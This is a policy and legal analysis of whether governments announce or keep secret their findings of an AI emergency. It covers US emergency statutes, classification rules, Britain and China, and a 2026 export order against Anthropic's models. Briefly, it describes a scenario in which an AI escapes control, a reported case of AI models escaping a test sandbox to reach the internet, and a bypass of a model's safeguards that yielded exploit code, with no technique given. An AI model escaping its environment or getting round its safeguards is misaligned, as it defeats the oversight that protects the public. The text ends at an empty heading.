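# Public versus classified determinations of an AI emergency

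## What a government decides when it finds an AI emergency

An AI emergency is a time-sensitive threat to national security or public safety that arises from an AI system or AI development. When a government concludes that it faces one, it can announce the conclusion or act on it while sharing it only with people who have clearance. There are many options between these two.

Suppose testers tell officials that an unreleased AI model can break into software that runs on most of the world's computers. No one has attacked anything yet, but the flaws are real, the software makers do not know about them, and other companies will probably have an equally capable model within months. Officials could tell the public immediately, or they could tell only the software makers. Or they could warn the big banks, ask the developer to hold the model back, and brief a few senators, while saying nothing in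 public.

In April 2026, US officials warned large banks about a risk from AI without declaring an emergency. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company had briefed senior US officials before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On the day of the announcement, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks in Washington, privately and at short notice, to make sure they knew of the risk. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) had reported the meeting by that Friday.

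### Determinations and declarations

A determination is an official conclusion that the conditions for emergency action exist. In a public determination, the government announces the conclusion and its general grounds. In a classified one, the government acts without an announcement, and only people authorised to see the determination know of it. A declaration is a formal public act that brings emergency powers into force.

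A politician can publicly call AI an emergency without any formal declaration. On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that AI is a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out that the speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare one. A government can also make a formal determination without announcing it. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency determines whether a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and nothing in the order requires a public notice.

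Before a government can determine that there is an AI emergency, the news has to reach someone with the authority to decide. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, through named contacts and phone lines staffed day and night. Even then the report can stall. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a junior official who hears of a dangerous capability and does not know whom to tell, and a senior official who hears of it and does not see why it is dangerous.

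There is also no agreed threshold for when an AI emergency exists. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response when people lose control of an AI system. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds that where thresholds exist, disagreement over whether a model has crossed one can block action. Interest in the problem extends to China. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that the country should set up systems for monitoring AI, warning of its risks early and responding to emergencies.

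Test results alone rarely settle whether there is an emergency. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would beat a well-defended system. One official might read those results as an emergency, and another as a warning to companies with poor security. Either judgement would be fairly uncertain, whether the government announced it or kept it secret.

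### The four parts of a finding

A finding has four parts, and officials can publish or withhold each of them, so "Should the government go public?" is too coarse a question. The table sets out the parts for the imagined software case and its real counterpart.

| Part of the finding | In the software case | In April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| That a finding exists | Officials have concluded that the model creates an emergency | No declaration; a White House adviser spoke on television of "a sense of urgency" |
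| Its general grounds | The model can find and exploit flaws in common software | Anthropic published them |
| The technical evidence | The flaws themselves, and working methods of attack | Anthropic published details of some repaired flaws and held back details of unrepaired ones |
| The measures taken | A delayed release, calls to software makers, a warning to banks | Anthropic announced the limited release; the bank meeting came out through the press |

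A government can publish some of the evidence and withhold the rest. For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal what the document says, but once the company releases the document, anyone can check that the two match and that the company therefore had the document when it published the hash. The AI Security Institute instead published scores, the limits of its tests and advice to organisations, but nothing that would help an attacker break into a particular system.

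Measures are the hardest part to keep separate from the others. A bank executive who receives an urgent summons from the Treasury knows that officials are worried about something, even if they have announced no finding. A developer's customers may draw the same conclusion when a model they were expecting does not appear. A government can more easily announce a finding, give the grounds in a sentence, and keep its measures secret.

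### Who would hear, and what they would do

Legislators could question officials, approve funding, or extend or cut back the powers in use, but at present they may not know there is anything to ask about. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that an interagency working group report regularly to Congress on emerging AI risks and the options for dealing with them.

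The developer that built the model can delay its release, guard it more closely and explain the test results. Officials may badly need that explanation because expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, as CNAS observes. Other developers, if told, would check whether their own models can do the same thing, and would also learn that it can be done.

Defenders are the people and organizations that can reduce the harm if warned, such as software maintainers, banks, utilities and hospitals. They need different information. A maintainer cannot repair a flaw without its details. Anthropic reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, to its maintainers, who fixed it. A hospital that only uses the affected software does not need the details, but it does need to know that it should install updates promptly, restrict who has access and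 keep good logs, which is roughly what the AI Security Institute advised.

Investors would sell, starting in the software case with the companies whose products contain the flaws and those that depend most on those products. If the government published the grounds without the evidence, investors would have to guess which companies these were. Regulators have investors in mind when they choose whom to warn; every bank at the April meeting was one whose failure could threaten the wider financial system.

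Members of the public could respond by updating their devices, withdrawing their savings or pressing their representatives for an explanation, and officials worry about which they would do. In 2025 the research organisation RAND ran four exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's national security team during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in two of the four exercises chose to discuss how the public would react. At first they wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their preferred response. Later they also asked how people might try to protect themselves.

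Allies run the same software and would want to warn their own institutions. Bloomberg reported that by the end of the week of the Washington meeting, the Bank of Canada had met with Canada's major banks about Mythos, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

Rival states could search for the flaws before anyone repairs them, try to steal the model, or hurry to build their own. They could also help. Players in the RAND exercises had to respond to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, without knowing who was behind it. They regarded the attack as an act of war if China had done it, but wanted China's rapid cooperation in locking down networks if an AI system had done it on its own. Smith and colleagues stress that the two responses are mutually exclusive, so officials cannot know whether to withhold information from a rival or ask for its help until they know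 the cause.

### Five kinds of emergency

What a government might keep secret depends on the kind of emergency. In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues gave an early account of the possibilities, using three scenarios.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new model to automate its own research, and progress speeds up tenfold. The safety team asks for a pause, but the leadership refuses because it fears a less careful competitor will get there first. Researchers gradually stop understanding the experiments, and the system ends up acting beyond anyone's control. Part of this has already happened. In July 2026, as CNAS has noted, OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known incident in which AI models escaped an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Secrecy towards other governments is especially harmful in this scenario, because the system may be running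 on their networks and they won't know to look for it.

In another scenario a foreign state steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. Wasil and colleagues imagine that the developer had paused work on the model until it had better safeguards, and that the state, which probably had an insider's help with the theft, continues the work without them. No one can take the weights back. Secrecy before the theft protects the intelligence that revealed the plan, but afterwards the thief already knows what happened, so secrecy only hides it from everyone else.

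In the biological misuse scenario, a company publicly releases a model's weights after tests suggest that its safeguards will stop it from helping with biological weapons. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards. The model can then help people design pathogens and buy the materials without alerting the suppliers who screen orders. The dangerous information is the technique for bypassing the safeguards. Even a warning without details that the safeguards had failed would prompt people to look for that technique, and no one can recall the model once its weights are public.

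Another kind of emergency is a sudden jump in capability inside a single company, with no escape, theft or attack. Examples are the software case and a possibility that Wasil and colleagues mention briefly, a model that does five to ten years' worth of military research in one year. The model's existence is itself sensitive, because rivals who learn of it would know what is achievable and where to go to steal it. Publicity is also hard to undo. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once other states know that a catastrophically dangerous model exists, deleting it may not reassure them, because it could be infeasible to prove that every copy is gone.

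The other kind of emergency is a breakthrough abroad. A government learns, most likely through intelligence, that a foreign laboratory has built something that threatens it, perhaps a system that could undermine nuclear deterrence. The government has no domestic developer to restrain. Secrecy protects the source more than the technology, because the laboratory already has the technology and would want to find out who disclosed it.

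### Reasons for openness and for secrecy

Those who favour openness argue that defenders cannot fix flaws they do not know about, and that there are too many defenders for officials to notify individually. They also point to accountability, since legislators and voters can contest an emergency measure only if they know of it, and a government that never has to explain its emergencies may declare more of them. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that fear of AI catastrophe threatens to make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs. A further reason is trust. Commenting on the classified threshold for AI models, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) said that confidence in the approach would depend on balancing transparency and oversight by Congress against national security.

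The first argument for secrecy is that spreading true information can cause harm, a risk known as an information hazard. A description detailed enough to help someone repair a flaw would also help an attacker exploit it. Intelligence agencies add that publication can expose their sources. Disclosure may also cause alarm, leading people to rush to withdraw savings and investors to sell. CNAS warns that panic after an incident could set American AI back by years, though it recommends well-practised response plans rather than secrecy. Developers may tell officials less if they expect the information to be made public. A rival that hears of a breakthrough may also decide that waiting for its own is too risky.

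## What the law allows to be kept secret

Whether a US president may keep the finding of an AI emergency secret depends mostly on which power the president wants to use. Some statutes grant extra powers only after a published declaration. Others require a written determination that never has to be shown to anyone outside the government, and some require no finding of an emergency.

Much of this pattern follows from the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to publish generally applicable rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Agencies cannot enforce an unpublished rule against a person who lacked "actual and timely notice" of it. A secret rule therefore cannot bind every developer in the country, though a private letter can bind the company that receives it if a statute authorises the letter.

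### Powers that follow a public declaration

The National Emergencies Act dates from 1976. Its opening section, *Termination of existing declared emergencies* in the U.S. Code, cancelled the powers that presidents still held under old declarations, effective two years later. For later emergencies, the president must send a proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register. Powers that other statutes reserve for a national emergency take effect only after the president specifically declares one under this procedure.

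Congress did not define a national emergency or set a standard of evidence, so a president can declare one while publishing few details to justify it. President Bush gave his grounds in one sentence on 14 September 2001, citing the attacks three days earlier and the "continuing and immediate threat" of more. President Trump's proclamation on Covid-19 in March 2020 was longer and included a figure of 1,645 infected people in 47 states. For an AI emergency, a sentence about a serious cyber threat from advanced models would probably be enough. The president would not have to name the model or its developer, or release any test results.

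The U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by Executive order* also bars officials from using an emergency power until the president has publicly specified the statute behind it, either in the declaration or in a published executive order. The 2001 proclamation listed nine provisions, most of them about military personnel. Orders issued during a public emergency can still be confidential, because significant ones go to Congress "under means to assure confidentiality where appropriate". The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice.

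The president may suspend the publication requirement only if an attack on the continental United States occurs or is threatened, and the president determines that printing the Federal Register is impracticable or would not properly inform the public. The president must then set up another way to issue the documents. The Bush proclamation named an "Emergency Federal Register" for this purpose. The exception is meant for a breakdown in the country's communications, so using it to hide a finding about an AI model would be a stretch.

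The most useful powers that depend on a declaration come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the country, and must declare an emergency about that threat. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* lets the president block or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. These powers suit the theft of a model or a breakthrough abroad, but fit poorly when an American company loses control of its own system, because the threat and the property may both be domestic.

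Under an exception in IEEPA, the president cannot regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", a category that includes publications, films and CD-ROMs. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights also qualify, though the exception does not cover some exports that the government already controls for security reasons.

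Congress gets more information than the public does. The U.S. Code requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using the powers, and to report to it immediately on using them. The report must cover the circumstances, why they amount to an extraordinary threat, the powers and actions planned, why those actions are necessary, and which foreign countries they affect. Follow-up reports are due every six months. These provisions do not require the president to publish the reports.

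If a company challenges a determination that rests on classified information, the government may also keep that information secret in court by showing it to the judge without the company or its lawyers present. Constitutional due process sets some limit on this. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), which arose under a different statute, concerned President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned company sell wind farms near a Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence.

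A president who wants to avoid announcing a new emergency might rely on an existing one. IEEPA requires a new declaration for any "new threat", but presidents have renewed some broad emergencies for years, including one that President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad. Officials could argue that a foreign attack using an AI model is part of the same threat. That argument would be fairly strong for ordinary hacking but weak for a loss of control over an AI system.

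### Powers that need no public declaration

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct industry. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can require a company to put certain contracts ahead of all others if he "deems" them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He does not have to declare an emergency first. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) explains that Congress has also expanded the meaning of national defense to include responses to natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies.

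The act's publication duties apply to general rules. The U.S. Code requires at least 30 days of public comment on new regulations, although an official can waive this for a temporary regulation by publishing a finding of urgency. It also requires the president to publish designations of scarce materials that people may not hoard. No comparable duty applies to an order that gives one contract priority, which goes to the company that has to fill it. An administration could therefore require a cloud provider to give government testers first use of its computers while keeping the reasons classified. Forbidding the release of an AI model would be harder, because the act is mainly a tool for making companies produce things. Using it to control general distribution in the civilian market requires a finding that the material is scarce and critical.

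The act also lets the government require companies to provide information. In 2023, President Biden used its provision for industrial surveys to order developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in 2025. Under the provision, the government must keep what it collects confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense.

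These powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) recorded an extension from January to 30 September 2026, and in August Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* still listed that end date for most of them. The administration was nonetheless announcing projects under the act in October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). For one of them, a gas pipeline to New York, it relied on a presidential determination from April that natural gas capacity was critical to defense operations. National defense interpreted this broadly can surely include a dangerous AI model.

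Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which covers the electricity grid, comes closest to a fully secret emergency power. Under the act, a grid security emergency includes a malicious electronic act, or the imminent danger of one, that disrupts the devices and networks the grid depends on. Once the president gives the energy secretary a written determination, the secretary may issue emergency orders to utilities "with or without notice, hearing, or report". The orders expire after 15 days, and the president must make another written determination for each renewal.

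Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an emergency counts as declared as soon as the secretary has the president's written determination. Neither of them has to tell the public, although the U.S. Department of Energy (2018) describes the secretary's power as arising after the president "declares" an emergency, which sounds public. The president must promptly tell the relevant committees of Congress what the determination contains and why it was necessary. Officials must also, where practicable, give key staff at the affected utilities temporary access to classified information. Congress has required publication for another energy emergency power in the U.S. Code, under which the president must publish every order and report to Congress within five days.

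An AI-assisted attack on the grid by a foreign state would fall within section 215A. An attack by an AI system acting on its own might not, because it is unclear whether software can commit a "malicious act". Government lawyers would presumably argue that it can. Where the section applies, the secretary could issue orders to utilities and others who own, operate or use critical electric infrastructure. A data centre might count as a user, but an order to it would still have to be necessary to protect the grid.

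An is-informed letter is a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that a named export now needs a licence. The department regulates exports mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, Commerce can privately require a licence for activities that it finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Its regulations also allow these letters for some military uses and for advanced computing. An official may give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days.

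Congress exempted these decisions from the usual rulemaking procedures and the usual route to judicial review, so the company has little chance of testing the finding in court. The letters suit an AI emergency because access by a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. They are also the most likely basis for an order that Anthropic received in June 2026. But the required finding is hard to apply to a model that is dangerous because it can hack, since hacking is not a weapon of mass destruction in the ordinary legal sense. Export rules also generally exclude software that is already public, so a letter would not restrict a model whose weights anyone can download.

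### Covert action and classified directives

The president can authorise covert action abroad by signing a finding. The law defines covert action as an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions in another country while keeping the American role hidden. The president must determine in writing that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding can come up to 48 hours after the decision, but the president cannot authorise an operation retroactively.

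The intelligence committees of Congress normally receive the finding before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may restrict it to eight people: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two committees. The president may also tell them afterwards, with reasons for the delay. A covert operation to sabotage a foreign laboratory's training run could therefore rest on a finding that fewer than a dozen legislators ever see. The finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any federal statute, and the law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, so it gives the president no basis for secretly restraining a domestic developer.

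The military does not need a covert action finding for many of its cyber operations, because Congress has defined clandestine military activity in cyberspace as a traditional military activity. The defense secretary must instead notify the armed services committees of sensitive operations within 48 hours.

Presidents also give their agencies classified instructions, under names that change with each administration. The Justice Department concluded in 2000 that such a directive can have the same legal force as an executive order, and the law does not require the publication of orders that bind only federal agencies and their staff. President Obama's 2012 directive on cyber operations became public only because Edward Snowden leaked it. Other directives are public, such as a June 2026 memorandum on bringing frontier models into national security work, which the Congressional Research Service's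 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes.

A directive can order agencies to test a model, guard a data centre or repair government networks, but it gives them no new power over private companies. The Supreme Court confirmed this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The same limit explains why Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. If a model crosses the order's classified threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days to examine it before other trusted partners get access. Developers may decline, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A secret determination under this order therefore triggers only a request, and an administration would need one of the statutes above to compel the developer.

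### Orders drafted in advance

Presidential emergency action documents are draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials prepare in peacetime so a president can sign them within minutes in a crisis. The practice goes back to planning for nuclear war under President Eisenhower, but there is no evidence that any president has signed one of these documents. The current drafts are secret, and no statute requires the executive to show them to Congress.

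Outsiders know what they do from older records and budget papers, many of them gathered by the Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute in New York. Drafts from the Cold War would have let the government detain people it considered dangerous, censor the news and suspend the Federal Register. Papers from the George W. Bush administration refer to a draft based on section 706 of the Communications Act, under which a president who proclaims a war or a threat of war may close or take over communications networks. Officials trying to contain an AI system spreading across the internet would find the same power attractive.

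Nobody outside the government can say whether a draft exists for an AI emergency. If one does, signing it would add nothing to the president's legal authority. A document that relied on the National Emergencies Act or on section 706 would still need a public proclamation. But because any draft would be secret until then, Congress and the courts would first read the plan during the crisis, when they could no longer consider it calmly.

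### What officials may classify

None of these powers by itself makes information secret. The rules for classifying information are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An authorised official may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and only if the official can identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. Those relevant to AI include intelligence sources, scientific and technological matters related to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, officials must not classify it.

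To be classified, information must belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. This matters for AI because much of the evidence comes from private companies. Under this order, the National Security Agency can classify its own tests of a model, but not tests that a developer ran for itself. When Anthropic published the general grounds for concern about Mythos in April 2026, it was disclosing its own findings.

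The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. Suppose a federal laboratory had approved a model a month before it turned out to be dangerous. Officials could classify the technique that made it dangerous, but they could not classify the approval merely because it looks bad. In practice, both facts may be in the same document, and an official who wants to withhold both can usually give an acceptable reason.

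Enforcement is weak. People with clearance who believe information should not be classified may challenge the classification and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. The order provides for sanctions against those who wilfully or negligently classify too much, but sanctions are very rare. In 2011 William Leonard, a former head of the office that oversees classification, sought sanctions after the government charged an intelligence official over a document Leonard thought harmless. The office rejected his complaint. The order also creates no rights that a private person can enforce, and a president can rewrite it at any time.

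Members of the public can sue for a record under the Freedom of Information Act, and a judge may then examine whether the agency classified it properly. Judges seldom overrule an agency's prediction that disclosure would cause harm. In 2012 a federal court ordered the release of a document about the American position in old trade negotiations, but an appeals court reversed the decision the next year. A requester must also know what to ask for. If the existence of a finding is classified, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it has one.

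### Britain and China

The British power for extreme emergencies is more open than most American ones. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to communications or to supplies of money and energy, so a severe AI-enabled cyberattack would qualify. The need must be urgent, and the emergency must have happened or be about to happen.

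Whoever makes the regulations must begin them by stating the nature of the emergency and declaring that the measures are proportionate. The government therefore has to disclose the emergency, though it can keep the evidence for it secret. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. These conditions are strict enough that ministers used other laws instead, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

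Britain has a confidential alternative for communications companies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a national security notice requiring it to take specified steps. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the operator may not reveal it without permission. Whether an AI developer counts as a telecommunications operator would depend on the service it provides. An American "is-informed" letter does not need a judge's approval, and the export rules do not forbid the company from talking about it.

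China organises emergencies by phase and severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes how the country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, warning, response and recovery, and how the national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Technical guidelines for generative AI, updated that September, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines are only recommendations, but they give Chinese officials a more explicit severity scale for AI incidents than American officials have.

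The Emergency Response Law requires the authorities to release information promptly and accurately, and forbids anyone to spread false information about an emergency. But the state secrets law also covers science, technology and the economy, and officials decide which of the two laws applies. Until 2005 they treated even the death tolls of natural disasters as state secrets. Since 2021 companies have had to report software flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may pass unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

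### Measures that could rest on a secret finding

The table compares the powers. In every case the evidence can stay classified, so the last column shows what else can.

| Power | Required finding | Notice | What else may stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | A national emergency, which the act does not define | Congress and the Federal Register | Some later orders |
| IEEPA | An extraordinary threat, largely from abroad, and a declared emergency | As above, with reports to Congress | The reports to Congress |
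| Defense Production Act priority orders | The order is necessary or appropriate for national defense | The company | The order and its grounds |
| Grid emergency orders | A written determination of an actual or imminent grid emergency | Committees of Congress; the utilities concerned | The emergency and the orders |
| Is-informed letters | A risk of weapons-related or other listed uses | The exporter | The letter and its grounds |
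| Covert action | The action supports foreign policy objectives and is important to national security | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders | The operation and the American role |
| Classified directives | None fixed by statute | The agencies concerned | The whole directive |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | A serious threat and an urgent need for regulations | Parliament and the public | Little beyond the evidence |
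| China's emergency system | An incident, graded by severity | The public, as officials release information | Whatever officials treat as a state secret |

Acting on a secret finding, a US administration could lawfully require a developer to get a licence before giving foreigners access to a model, at least if the weapons-related or other listed grounds apply. It could claim priority on computing power, order utilities to protect the grid for 15 days at a time, sabotage a foreign project, and have its own agencies work on repairs. It could also ask a developer to delay a release or warn a bank, since requests don't require a statute.

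Freezing foreign-owned assets under IEEPA, calling up large numbers of reservists or taking over communications networks would require a public declaration, though a short one. No statute described here clearly authorises an order stopping an American company from releasing a model to Americans, and announcing the finding of an emergency would not supply that authority. The same is true of an industry-wide pause on training, which would also need published rules because it would have to bind companies that officials had never contacted.

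## How acting on an undisclosed finding has worked in practice

In June 2026 the US government acted on undisclosed findings about AI models in two connected cases. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of what new models can do. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two newest models, and the company shut them down worldwide. Officials declared no emergency in either case and relied on export rules and voluntary requests instead of emergency powers. The cases are still the best available evidence of what happens when a government restricts a model without publishing its reasons.

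### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quoted a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

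Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models.

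On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials with similar concerns. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no details. An administration official said the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company.

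Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and had no end date. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

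Lutnick explained much less about his reasons. Freifeld, who saw a copy for Reuters, reported that he warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. That phrase comes from the export regulations, and he neither gave facts to support it nor told Anthropic what it would have to fix. Six days later, four House members from both parties were still asking what criteria the department would use to lift the requirement, and whether other models had the same capability. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reproduces their letter.

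The order's terms left Americans free to use both models but covered foreigners even inside the United States, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, the company cut off everyone's access by about 10 p.m. Officials therefore got the complete withdrawal they had asked for at lunchtime, although they probably had no power to order it directly.

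The Commerce Department did not announce the order. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) broke the story that evening, and Anthropic confirmed it the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The statement described the order, the minute it arrived, and Anthropic's understanding of the reason for it. The company could hardly have stayed silent, since by its own count it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. A US official then confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

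### What the letter's text settled

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Until then, lawyers had been arguing about an order they had not read. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on the rule about military intelligence users and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Before the text was public, Just Security had incorrectly thought the most likely authority was the rule on weapons of mass destruction.

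The military intelligence rule fits a hacking tool better than the weapons rule does. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. But the rule concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered every foreigner, including a Canadian working in Boston. The firm called that scope unprecedented.

A more basic doubt was whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, since the user gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating it as one is "a considerable stretch". The House letter's signatories also raised a procedural objection, asking whether the department had skipped both the interagency review and the public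 notice that the section on emerging technologies normally calls for.

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers did. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order, The Next Web (2026) reported.

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic said publicly that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that a demonstration it had reviewed used the bypass to find a few minor software flaws that were already public. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described Anthropic's own tests of the Amazon report. The bypass had led Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write equivalent code. It concluded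 that the bypass gave access to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

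The government gave its side piecemeal, mostly through unnamed officials. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the fullest public account. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said the bypass made it possible to operate "a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's attitude. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said it received no details to act on in the first call.

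Another official gave Axios a different reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he did not describe. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the rules did not require them to.

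These reasons do not fit together well. If the danger was the bypass, Anthropic could fix it with a better safeguard. If the danger was a very capable model reaching the public before the government was ready, fixing one bypass would not help much. If the problem was the company's attitude, the technical evidence hardly mattered. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models addresses only the first concern. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models, yet only Anthropic received an order.

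Johnson, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, suggests a more coherent explanation, that the Amazon report persuaded officials that serious bypasses would soon follow. If so, pointing out that the first bypass was minor would be a weak reply. Anthropic itself expects someone to find a universal bypass eventually. But that fear would apply to any capable model with safeguards, and Anthropic pointed out that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

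Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but its account is specific, and Moussouris, who had read the report, supported it. The company was probably right, on the public evidence, that the bypass was minor, though nobody outside the government can say whether officials knew of something worse.

America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) supports the order, arguing that it kept powerful hacking tools from China and other adversaries, and that a company's revenue should not come before Americans' safety. The institute, a think tank friendly to the administration, also pointed out that Lutnick's letter named two models, so Anthropic's foreign employees could keep using a stronger one that the company had not yet announced. Some reports suggested that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June, while the controls were still in force. A private letter that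 names specific products can be written quickly, but new models can soon make it outdated.

### How the controls ended

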